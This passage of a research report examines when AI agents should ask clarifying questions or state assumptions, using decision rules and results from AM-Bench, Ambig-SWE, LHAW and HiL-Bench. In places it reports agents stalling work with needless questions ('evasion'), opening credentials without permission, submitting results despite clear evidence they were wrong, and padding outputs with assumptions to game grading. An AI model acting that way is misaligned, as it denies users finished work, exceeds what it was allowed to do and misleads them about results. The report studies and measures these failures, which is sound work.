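Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate on the full version. The estimated gain is 24.1 percentage points when the goal is missing but only 3.2 points when the constraints are missing. The second gain is small mostly because agents rarely asked about constraints. Had they asked in every run, the formula would give 76.5%, the success rate on the full version. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user's reply restores everything that was missing, and it ignores any violation before the question.

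AM-Bench also shows how much allowing several attempts would raise scores. With an ambiguous goal, 25.0% of single runs succeeded, but at least one of three runs succeeded in 39.7% of cases. Some of that increase is unrelated to ambiguity, because the success rate on the full version also rises, from 76.5% to 85.0%. The rule can change which system looks better. Across the six reduced versions, Codex succeeded at least once in three runs more often than the harness NullClaw (36.1% against 28.1%), but NullClaw succeeded in all three more often (12.1% against 9.7%). When the constraints were missing, extra attempts made no difference because no run succeeded.

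### Credit for a stated assumption

An agent that can't ask a question can still tell the user how it understood the request. If someone asks for a list of Fresno schools, the agent might list the schools in Fresno County and note that choice. A user who meant the city can see the problem immediately. Without the note, the user might put the wrong list in a report.

In the three-reading example, an agent that silently delivers the likeliest reading satisfies the user 60% of the time. Suppose it adds a note, and correcting a wrong choice loses a fifth of the task's value. If the user always notices the mismatch, the average value rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the user notices half the time, it is 0.76. A note at the top of a short reply is therefore worth more than the same note buried in a long one, because the user is more likely to see it.

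Most graders ignore such notes. SWE-bench runs tests on the code, and AM-Bench checks files and logged actions. The nearest precedent is AmbigQA, whose stricter scores credit a correct answer only to the extent that the system's rewritten question matches the reference one. One of these scores compares only the words that the system changed. For "Who made the play the crucible?", the reference changes "made" to "wrote". A system that instead adds "in 2012" gets no credit under this score, even though the two rewritten questions are nearly identical. A grader for agents could similarly reward a note only if it identifies the point that the task left open, so "I made some reasonable assumptions" would get no credit.

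A result that differs from the author's reading should pass on the strength of a note if it meets four conditions:

- The agent could not have settled the point from the instruction, the files or its tools.
- The assumption is a defensible reading, and the note states it clearly enough for the user to reject it.
- The result is correct under that reading.
- The user can correct a wrong choice cheaply, before it does any harm.

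The last condition excludes the violations in AM-Bench. An agent that opens a packet of credentials and then reports that it assumed it had permission has already exposed the credentials. It would have had to ask first, and whether asking is worthwhile depends on how the burden of a question compares with the harm of a wrong guess.

Agents could abuse this rule by attaching a long list of assumptions to every result. Clean tasks offer some protection, because an assumption that contradicts a clear instruction should fail even if the agent states it openly. Graders could also limit the number of assumptions they read, as the Royal College limits answers, or deduct marks for assumptions about points that were never ambiguous.

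Builders who want to keep the author's reading can publish two scores, one for matching it and one that also credits stated assumptions. In django-16667, an agent that widened the handler and told the user that the form would repeat an oversized year would fail on the first score and could pass on the second. An agent that made the same change without telling the user would fail on both.

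## When a question is worth its cost

A stated assumption lets the user correct a wrong choice after the agent has done the work. If a correction would come too late or require too much rework, the agent may do better to ask first. But a question interrupts the user and delays the work, and an agent running overnight may sit idle until someone answers. In the 1960s, Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed a way to weigh such drawbacks by valuing information according to how much it improves the decision that follows.

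### The rule

The calculation needs these quantities:

- θ is a reading of the task, and b(θ) is the probability the agent gives it.
- a is an action the agent could take, including doing nothing, and U(a, θ) is its value to a user who meant θ.
- m is a possible answer to the question, P(m) is its probability, and b_m(θ) is the probability of θ after the agent hears m.
- c is the cost of asking, in the same units as U.

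The value of the best action now is:

V_act = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(a, θ)

The value of asking and then taking the best action is:

V_ask = Σ P(m) × [max over a of Σ b_m(θ) U(a, θ)] − c

The agent should ask if V_ask is greater than V_act.

Before c is subtracted, asking has at least as high an expected value as acting without asking, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Asking has a higher expected value only if some possible answer would change the agent's action.

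Suppose a task has two readings, and the likelier one has probability p. A right result scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and asking a question has a cost c but reveals which reading is right. Guessing the likelier reading scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and asking scores 1 − c. The agent should ask when c is below 2(1 − p). That limit is 0.6 at p = 0.7 and 0.1 at p = 0.95.

Other assumptions move the limit a long way:

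| Situation | Highest worthwhile cost at p = 0.7 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A wrong result costs 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| The answer is right 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0 |
| The user always notices a wrong result, and correcting it costs 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The user notices half the time, and correcting it costs 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.055 |

If a wrong result scores −L, guessing yields p − (1 − p)L on average, and the limit on the question's cost becomes (1 − p)(1 + L). Asking can therefore be worthwhile even when the agent is fairly sure, if a wrong guess would do irreversible harm. At p = 0.7 and L = 10, guessing is worse than doing nothing, so asking is worthwhile at any cost below 1.

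If the user's answer is right with probability r, the limit is 2(r − p). Users usually know what they want, but they may misunderstand the question or reply without thinking. When r is below p, the agent should keep its original guess whatever the user replies, so asking doesn't help even if it carries no penalty.

Easy correction has the largest effect in the table. If the user notices a wrong result with probability n and correcting it carries a penalty of k, the limit is (1 − p)(2 − n(2 − k)). The agent rarely needs to ask before writing a draft that the user will read carefully, but it often needs to ask before sending an email on the user's behalf.

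All of this depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. An agent that believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.7 will not ask questions costing between 0.1 and 0.6, even though they are worth asking. In django-16667, the surrounding code pointed so clearly to the widened handler that a confident agent would have seen little reason to ask Slak.

### Estimating the value of an answer

A real agent isn't given a list of readings and their probabilities, so it has to estimate them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) introduced REVOIR, a system that uses a language model for each part of the calculation.

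When REVOIR receives an ambiguous question, the model generates five possible meanings and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR converts the scores to probabilities. The model then drafts an answer and rates it against each meaning to estimate V_act. It also writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates how a user with each meaning would reply, updates the probabilities, and rates the answer it would then give. The average rating, minus a penalty for the exchange, is the estimate of V_ask. REVOIR sends the user the best question only if its value is higher than that of answering immediately.

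The cost depends on how many words the user is willing to read and write per message. A message within that budget has a cost of 0, and the cost rises to 1 at twice the budget. The formula penalises long messages but not frequent ones, so a tenth short question still has a cost of 0.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA collection. A simulated user knew the intended meaning, and a language model rated the final answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly scored 0.495, while an agent that saw the correct answer and rephrased it scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions and 0.553 with 5.6, and the higher score closed a little under half of the gap between those two results. An ordinary agent that generated 20 candidate responses at each turn scored slightly higher, at 0.564, but needed more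 computation.

REVOIR also behaved as the rule predicts when answers were easy to correct. When the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer exchanges in total than the other methods. Extra reasoning did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini, running as an ordinary agent, asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above low.

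The second test used cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but with one-eleventh of the questions. The test provides little evidence about the trade-off between questions and results, because the penalty for each question was only 0.0005.

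REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early. Suppose a task has two independent gaps, each with two equally likely readings, and the result is right only if the agent gets both. Guessing is right a quarter of the time, so doing nothing is better. After one answer, the agent would still be right only half the time, for an expected value of 0, so a single question never seems worth asking. But asking both questions has an expected value of 1 − 2c, which makes it worthwhile whenever c is below 0.5.

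### Estimating how much an answer reveals

A simpler approach is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all readings are equally likely and zero when one reading is certain. A question's *information gain* is the expected drop in entropy once the user answers.

Information gain doesn't measure what is at stake. If an agent thinks a trip is equally likely to be for work or pleasure, asking which would provide one bit of information, the maximum for two options. But if the same flight is best either way, the answer is worth nothing. An agent that is 95% sure it may delete a folder would gain only 0.29 bits by asking, but if a wrong deletion carries a penalty of 10, that answer is worth 0.55.

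Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain instead. With Llama-3.1-8B on the ambiguous questions, it never scored above 0.540 when the user couldn't correct answers, even with an average of nine questions asked. When the user could correct them, its best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

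Information gain works better when the uncertainty is about details the task needs. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. They added a small model, the clarifier, that reviews the result of each tool call the agent makes. If a call fails because the customer left out a detail, the clarifier can ask for it. The agent therefore tries to find the information itself before the clarifier asks the customer.

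They trained the clarifier by scoring each question Q and its answer A:

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here G is a written statement of the customer's true goal, L is its length in tokens (the pieces of words a language model processes), and x is the record of the task so far. P is the probability the model assigns to G. R is positive if the exchange made the true goal more probable, and zero if the clarifier asked nothing. The average R reached about 0.15 during training, which means an exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable. In use, nobody knows G in advance, so the clarifier relies on what it learned about which questions tend to help.

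Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five different agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They report that average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, although their figures for the individual agents average 27.0%. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. Success rose by 5.4 percentage points on the airline tasks, which is fewer than three extra successes per agent, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

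Most of the failures had little to do with missing information. One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when requests were vague and on 18% when it received the customer's full goal at the start. Asking good questions with the clarifier raised its success rate to 17.8%, nearly the most that information alone could achieve, but it still failed more than four tasks in five.

When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, success increased at first and then levelled off or fell. Extra information, even if useless, can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off. But a language model can lose track of what matters in a long conversation, so a pointless question can make an agent do worse even if the user doesn't mind answering it.

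### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, asks for much the same comparison as the rule. The October 2025 version tells models to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". A model should first try to fill a gap from the context or from trusted sources such as files and the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task and mention what information would help, unless a wrong assumption would be too costly or the request is too unclear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later revisions and mention no change to this advice, though both included small edits that the notes don't describe.

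Several of the document's examples fit the calculation. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. The user will notice a wrong guess at once and lose only a few seconds. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the model should propose archiving them instead and show which newsletters it would cancel before it cancels any. When a developer wants code translated and only code in reply, the model shouldn't ask where the code will run, but it can state its assumption in a comment.

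Another example fits the rule less well. When a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI says the model should ask about tone and shared memories, and counts a generic draft as a violation. But a draft is easy to correct, so the rule might favour writing one and asking for details in the same message. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI recommends combining questions with preliminary work where possible.

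The Model Spec also sets limits that an agent may not cross, whatever the expected value of doing so. For larger jobs, the user and the agent agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The agent must seek approval before going beyond that scope, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. Under the expected-value rule, an agent that was 99% sure of approval might go ahead, but a fixed limit protects the user if that confidence is misplaced.

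OpenAI also warns that constant requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. Each needless question makes the answers to later ones less reliable, an effect that is easy to miss when considering one question at a time. In the worked example, this lowers r, which reduces the value of asking about something important.

### What a benchmark would have to state

In the earlier request with p = 0.7, suppose asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome. If the agent guesses silently and nobody catches a mistake, the expected value is 0.4. Asking yields 0.9. If the agent guesses but states its assumption, and the user always notices a wrong assumption and can correct it at a loss of 0.2, the expected value is 0.94, so stating the assumption is best. If a mistake is permanent, a note afterwards doesn't help, and the agent should ask. Silence is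 best when the point is so minor that even reading a note would waste the user's time.

A grader needs to know the stakes, how disruptive a question would be, and the chance of a later correction to judge whether an agent should have asked or proceeded without asking. Most benchmarks leave these out. Some remove the choice by accident, as SWE-bench does by giving the agent nobody to ask.

OpenAI's tests show how to supply some of this information. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each with a note for the grader describing a compliant response. OpenAI's models complied in 72% to 89% of cases. The tests don't yet cover agents at work, and the overall score doesn't weight cases by importance, so a needless question can count as much as a harmful guess. Such notes also reflect one company's policy. Anthropic's public account of how its models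 should behave, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is written for its general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones.

A benchmark can instead report results at several prices. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this by subtracting a fixed amount from an answer's score for every question or correction. Applied to their results for Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of price determines which approach looks best:

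| Approach | Average questions | Score if questions are free | Each costs 0.01 | Each costs 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.479 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 0.497 | 0.386 |

The agent also needs to know how much a question would disturb the user and how serious a mistake would be. If the instructions don't mention that the user is in a meeting or that a mistake would be permanent, the agent has to guess before it can decide whether to ask.

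## What clarifying questions gain in experiments

To measure how much clarifying questions help, researchers usually take a task that agents can already solve and remove part of the instruction. They give the missing part to a simulated user, normally a language model. They then test the agent with the shortened instruction alone, with the shortened instruction and the simulated user available to answer questions, and with the full instruction.

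Let N be the success rate without questions, Q the rate with them and F the rate with full information. Researchers report the result in different ways:

gain in percentage points = Q − N

relative gain = (Q − N) / N

share of the loss recovered = (Q − N) / (F − N)

The relative gain can be large just because N is small. The share recovered is a better guide to how well the agent asked questions and used the answers, because it compares the gain with the most that the missing information should add.

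### Fixing bugs from a summary

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, applied this design to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o summarise each issue so vaguely that a coding agent should not be able to solve it. GPT-4o also played the person who had reported the bug. It could see the full issue and the developers' discussion, and had to reply "I don't have that information" to any question they didn't answer. The test, later named Ambig-SWE, allowed up to three exchanges, and the agent could ask several questions in each.

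Claude Haiku 3.5 had the largest relative gain, scoring 74% higher with questions than without. It solved 26.8% of the tasks with questions, which implies about 15% without them, a gain of about 11 percentage points. Its score with questions was about 80% of its score with the full issue, which implies a full-issue score of about 34%. Questions therefore recovered roughly 60% of the score it lost when given the summary instead of the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also reached about 80% of its full-issue score, while two open-weight models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%.

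The agents asked questions because their prompt told them that the user was holding back helpful details and that they should begin by asking for them. Without that instruction, they went ahead on most tasks without asking. Qwen 3 Coder, which the researchers added later, skipped the questions even with the instruction, until they added a phase in which it could write only questions. The 74% therefore measures how much answers help an agent that has to ask for them, and a developer who only adds a way to ask questions should expect a smaller benefit.

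The full-information condition isn't a true ceiling either, because the simulated user had a list of the files that needed changing, which agents working from the full issue did not receive. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations on 9% of the tasks and solved 59.5% of those, compared with 37.9% of the rest. The tasks on which it asked may have been easier, so the file names may not explain the whole difference. Unlike the simulated user, a person who reports a bug seldom knows which file to edit.

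The simulated user also knew only what the issue and discussion contained. If an agent had asked what the date widget in django-16667 should return, the user could not have answered from Slak's report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues assumed that every full issue in SWE-bench Verified was clear enough to solve, but later audits showed that many were not.

Some agents did better without asking questions than the summaries should have allowed. In one run, Qwen 3 Coder had only a vague summary of a problem with two-digit years in dates. It used its knowledge of internet standards to decide that the existing cut-off of 70 was wrong, and its fix was correct. Such successes may come from skill or from memory of the original fixes. Memorised answers raise N, which makes questions look less useful than they would be on a new bug.

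### Noticing that something is missing

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents could tell a vague instruction from a complete one. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers tried three prompts, from a neutral one that allowed questions to one that described asking as vital to success. The table gives each model's result under the prompt that worked best for it.

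| Model | Best prompt | Asked although the issue was complete | Did not ask although it had only the summary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong encouragement | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate encouragement | 24% | 9% | 84% |
| Deepseek-v2 | Neutral | 30% | 31% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong encouragement | 6% | 66% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong encouragement | 93% | 6% | 52% |
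| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An agent that always asks, or never does, scores 50%. Llama and Qwen therefore did no better than chance, for opposite reasons. The choice of prompt mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 74% with the neutral prompt to 89% with the prompt that most strongly encouraged questions, but Deepseek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew and fell from 69% to 51%.

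These cases should have been easy, because a summary contained on average only about 18% of the words in the full issue. But the scoring worked against careful agents. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would have counted as not asking.

All six models are now old, and newer systems do better on similar tests. *Ask or Assume* uses a separate agent to notice gaps in the instructions, so the agent writing the code doesn't have to stop to judge them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the tasks in an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, significantly more than a standard single agent.

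*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also mixes vague tasks with clean ones by removing information from half of the tasks in two older benchmarks. In the shopping benchmark WebShop, the shortened request keeps only the type of product and the price limit. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the agent may be told only to "put a mug somewhere".

The grading requires a question in every shortened task. This is reasonable if the user has a particular shelf in mind, but a user who asks for a mug to be put somewhere may not care where it goes. An agent that puts it on the nearest table has followed a defensible reading, yet the scoring counts this as failing to notice a gap in the request.

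### Sorting gaps by what agents did

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tried to avoid this problem by running agents on each shortened task before deciding whether the missing information mattered. They took tasks from SWE-bench Pro, from MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents can choose and use software tools, and from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. A language model identified pieces of each instruction, such as a file name or a time limit, and deleted one or two of them. Agents then attempted each shortened task several times, and the researchers classified the task by the results.

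| Class | Result of the trial runs | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently | 94 |
| Benign | Every run succeeded | 70 |

A benchmark that treated every deletion as a gap would penalize agents for not asking about things they could work out. This could happen in the benign class, which makes up a quarter of the 285 tasks.

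Pu and colleagues also removed shortened tasks that were still valid but had become different tasks. If the original instruction is to find all users aged 18 to 34 and the age range is deleted, the agent should list every user. That answer would fail the original grader only because the grader was written for a different task. A model judge removed a shortened task when all the runs had reached the same answer and that answer satisfied the new wording. This filter removed 18 of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany.

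The filter misses cases in which several answers are acceptable. In one *LHAW* example, the agent must make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue. After the deletion, the instruction is only to change their background colour. Three runs might choose yellow, grey and green. All three follow the instruction, but the filter would keep the task because the answers differ, and the task would count as outcome-critical because all three fail the grader. When the agent has nobody to ask, those are wrong fails. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out requests with several valid interpretations, but deleting a detail can easily create such a request.

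The classes also depend on which agent made the trial runs. Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical SWE-bench Pro tasks and all of the other 69, which suggests that its own runs determined the classes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 tasks without help. One agent may have to ask for information that another can find in the code or remember.

If the tasks were sorted based on GPT-5.2's runs, the results also overstate how much it gained from asking questions. It solved 71% of the 31 tasks with the simulated user available, but an agent that retries tasks it has just failed will solve some of them even if nothing else changes.

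### Where the gain comes from

Pu and colleagues tested five models and reported pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three runs. Averaging their results for the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks shows where questions helped:

| Class | Full instruction | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 97% | 65% | 73% |
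| Benign (20 tasks) | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly all the gain came from the outcome-critical tasks. In the benign tasks, questions made no difference on average, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with them.

On MCP-Atlas, average success fell from 96% to 44%, and clarifying questions raised it to 73%, recovering 56% of the overall loss. Questions recovered about a third of the loss on SWE-bench Pro and about a fifth on TheAgentCompany. The last two shares are rough because several shortened tasks can come from the same original.

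One reason for the difference is that some agents rarely asked questions. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and gained 22 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Yet agents with access to the simulated user had read in their prompt that an automatic grader would look for exact answers and that "this task may be missing critical information". Ordinary users give no such warning, since someone who knew that a detail was missing would probably just add it. Agents may well ask less in everyday work than they did here.

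Wording can also affect whether an agent notices a gap. Pu and colleagues deleted details from some versions of tasks from TheAgentCompany and replaced them with vague phrases in others. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the versions with deletions but only 19.2% of those with vague phrases. Agents seem to guess confidently when they read a phrase such as "the file", whereas they sometimes notice when a phrase is missing.

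In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and ran it on the MCP-Atlas tasks 300 times with each. When told that the user was sitting beside it and wanted no guesses, the agent asked 266 questions and its partial-credit score rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions therefore added only 8.9 points, less than half as much per question.

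The agent seems to have kept its questions for the tasks that needed them. It asked 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks when the user was waiting, and 0.22 on benign tasks when the user was busy. This roughly follows the expected-value rule, even though the agent had only a sentence or two about the user.

### Gaps that nobody could guess

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* uses tasks designed to make a question unavoidable. Trained annotators took 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database questions from the BIRD collection and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. Each gap has one exact answer, which appears nowhere in the instruction, the code or the database. The annotators could not use gaps that an experienced developer would fill correctly by habit, such as the number of times a program should retry a failed request. One of the paper's examples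 of a gap is the value a parser should return when it fails, the same kind of detail that Slak's report left open.

Every task then had to pass two checks. To show that questions were necessary, the designers ran reference models without any help and kept the task only if the models passed no more than 5% of the time. To show that the answers were sufficient, the designers gave the models all the answers at the start and required at least one model to come close to a 90% pass rate.

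The simulated user in this benchmark gives only fixed replies. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer word for word. Otherwise, it receives "irrelevant question". Each question can settle only one gap, and a very broad question settles none. In a check against human labels, the model recognised 91% of the relevant questions and wrongly rejected the rest.

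Many of the gaps appear only once the agent starts work. When the designers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions but no access to the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of the gaps.

The first models that the designers tested did very badly when they had to find the gaps themselves. These are their pass@3 figures:

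| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, questions allowed | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.3-Codex failed mainly because it asked too few questions. It averaged one per database task and 1.5 per coding task, although each task had nearly four gaps and each question could settle only one.

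The scoring is also all or nothing, so a single unsettled gap fails the task. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently of the others, finds all four in only 14% of runs. If it found each one 90% of the time, it would find all four in 66% of runs. A moderate improvement in noticing gaps can therefore raise the pass rate a lot, and an agent with a low pass rate may still ask many useful questions.

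Sometimes a model not only failed to ask a question but also ignored evidence of a problem. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find places with stable economic conditions. According to the database notes, the column economic_resilience did not exist in the working version, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to detect that something was wrong, but it didn't always ask a question when it did. A model judge examined 20 failed database runs in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up even though help was available. In 8 of them, Claude submitted a result despite having clear evidence that it was wrong.

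### The ranking in December 2026

Scale AI's online ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* shows how quickly this has changed. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT-6 Astra was eighth with 65.32. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the gap between Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra is too large to be due to chance.

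The ranking gives one number per model, which is almost certainly pass@3 with questions allowed, because 79.67% is 239 of the 300 tasks and most of the other scores also correspond to whole numbers of tasks. The benchmark's separate score for question quality would not produce that pattern.

These numbers should not be compared with the table above. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 in the ranking but only 24% in the paper on the coding and database tasks combined, while GPT-5.4 scores almost the same in both. Something about the runs must have changed for at least some models. Comparisons within the ranking are safer, and the best score there is now about twice that of Opus 4.6.

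The paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is therefore out of date. The four models in the table solved about 77% to 87% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start. The best current models solve about as many when they have to work out what is missing themselves. How much performance they still lose to missing information is unclear, since the ranking doesn't include their full-information scores.

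### After the user has answered

An agent can ask a good question and still fail the task. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of new information from the simulated user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%. Sonnet was better at programming even without asking questions, so it could make better use of the answers.

Longer conversations bring further difficulties. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) replaces the passive helper with a simulated user modelled on records of real coding sessions. This user starts with an incomplete request, reveals more requirements during the work, inspects the agent's files and asks for changes. The final tests are the same as in the original task, so any drop in performance comes from the conversation and not from harder code.

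The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as with the full instruction. They recovered most of what the user wanted, and missing information alone rarely caused their remaining failures. They introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements and broke working code while responding to feedback. An agent that scores well on *HiL-Bench*, where each answer is a single exact fact, could still have these problems with a user who keeps changing the request.

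### How far the results carry over

The size of the gain depends heavily on which gaps the researchers include. *HiL-Bench* excludes anything an agent could guess, so N is close to zero, which leaves questions as much room as possible to help. *LHAW* mixes kinds of gaps in proportions that Pu and colleagues chose. Half of their MCP-Atlas tasks are outcome-critical, and the five models gained about 28 percentage points on average with that mixture. If one task in ten were outcome-critical, three divergent and six benign, the same results would give a gain of about 7 points. None of these experiments measures which mixture is closer to ordinary requests.

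The simulated users are also unusually helpful. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than a real person. The one in *LHAW* sees the original instruction, the shortened one and a list of what was removed, and its job is to supply the exact missing values. It can therefore usefully answer a question that would puzzle someone who didn't know which detail was missing. If an agent asks about three details in one message, this user can answer all three, whereas the helper in *HiL-Bench* would answer at most one. Combining questions can therefore look efficient on *LHAW* but wasteful on *HiL-Bench*.

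Real users also sometimes give wrong answers, and the more gaps a task has, the more likely it is that at least one answer will be wrong. If an agent asks about all four gaps in a task and each answer is right 90% of the time, all four will be right only 66% of the time. Experiments in which a simulated user replies at once also leave out the delay of waiting for a real user to reply.

Users may also have no preference. Every gap in *HiL-Bench* has a single correct answer, so the helper never tells the agent to choose for itself. For the spreadsheet header or the mug, that might be the most natural reply. The agent would then have to make a sensible choice and continue, and a grader would be wrong to fail it for not choosing sky blue.

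These experiments mostly involve code, files and databases that the researchers can reset after each run, so a bad guess lowers a score but does no other harm. The experiments probably overstate the value of asking about small details that a user could easily correct, and understate the value of asking before irreversible actions.

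## Measuring whether an agent asks well

A pass rate measures how often an agent finishes its tasks, but not how much trouble it gives the user. Two agents can reach the same score, one by asking a single precise question and the other by asking thirty careless ones. Letting agents ask questions also allows *evasion*, in which an agent avoids work by asking questions that stall or hand back something it could have done or decided itself. A measure has to detect evasion without knowing its cause, because a transcript shows what an agent asked but not why.

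Suppose an agent working on django-16667 could write to Slak. It might evade the work in several ways:

- It asks which file contains the date widget, although a quick search would find it.
- It asks about everything, including the Python version, the comment style and the name of the new test.
- It asks "How would you like this fixed?", which leaves Slak to work out what the problem is.
- It asks again for something Slak has already told it.
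- It asks what the widget should return, gets an answer, and stops without changing the code.

Pu and colleagues check transcripts for some of these faults. Their checklist flags agents that repeat a question, ask for information the task already states, or ask three or more questions for little improvement. The check for needless questions mainly covers the task's text, so it may miss a question the agent could have answered by opening a file.

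### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with its three to five planted gaps per task, scores questions with two numbers. *Question precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. *Gap recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent settles by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps settled / gaps in the task

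Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the designers' example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and settles four of the gaps. Its recall is 80%, but only 4 of its 50 questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. A simple average of the two would be 44%. Ask-F1 uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number, so the score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that settled the same four gaps with eight questions would score 61.5%.

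Precision catches three of the five forms of evasion. A question that the files can answer never targets a planted gap, because the answers to those gaps appear nowhere in the files. Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and asking about everything adds many questions that target no gap.

The designers had tested ten models by spring 2026. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Database tasks: precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Coding tasks: precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
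|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 52% | 59% | 43% | 55% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 35% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 63% | 51% | 27% | 35% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 59% | 44% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 23% | 32% | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55% | 14% | 22% | 57% | 24% | 33% |

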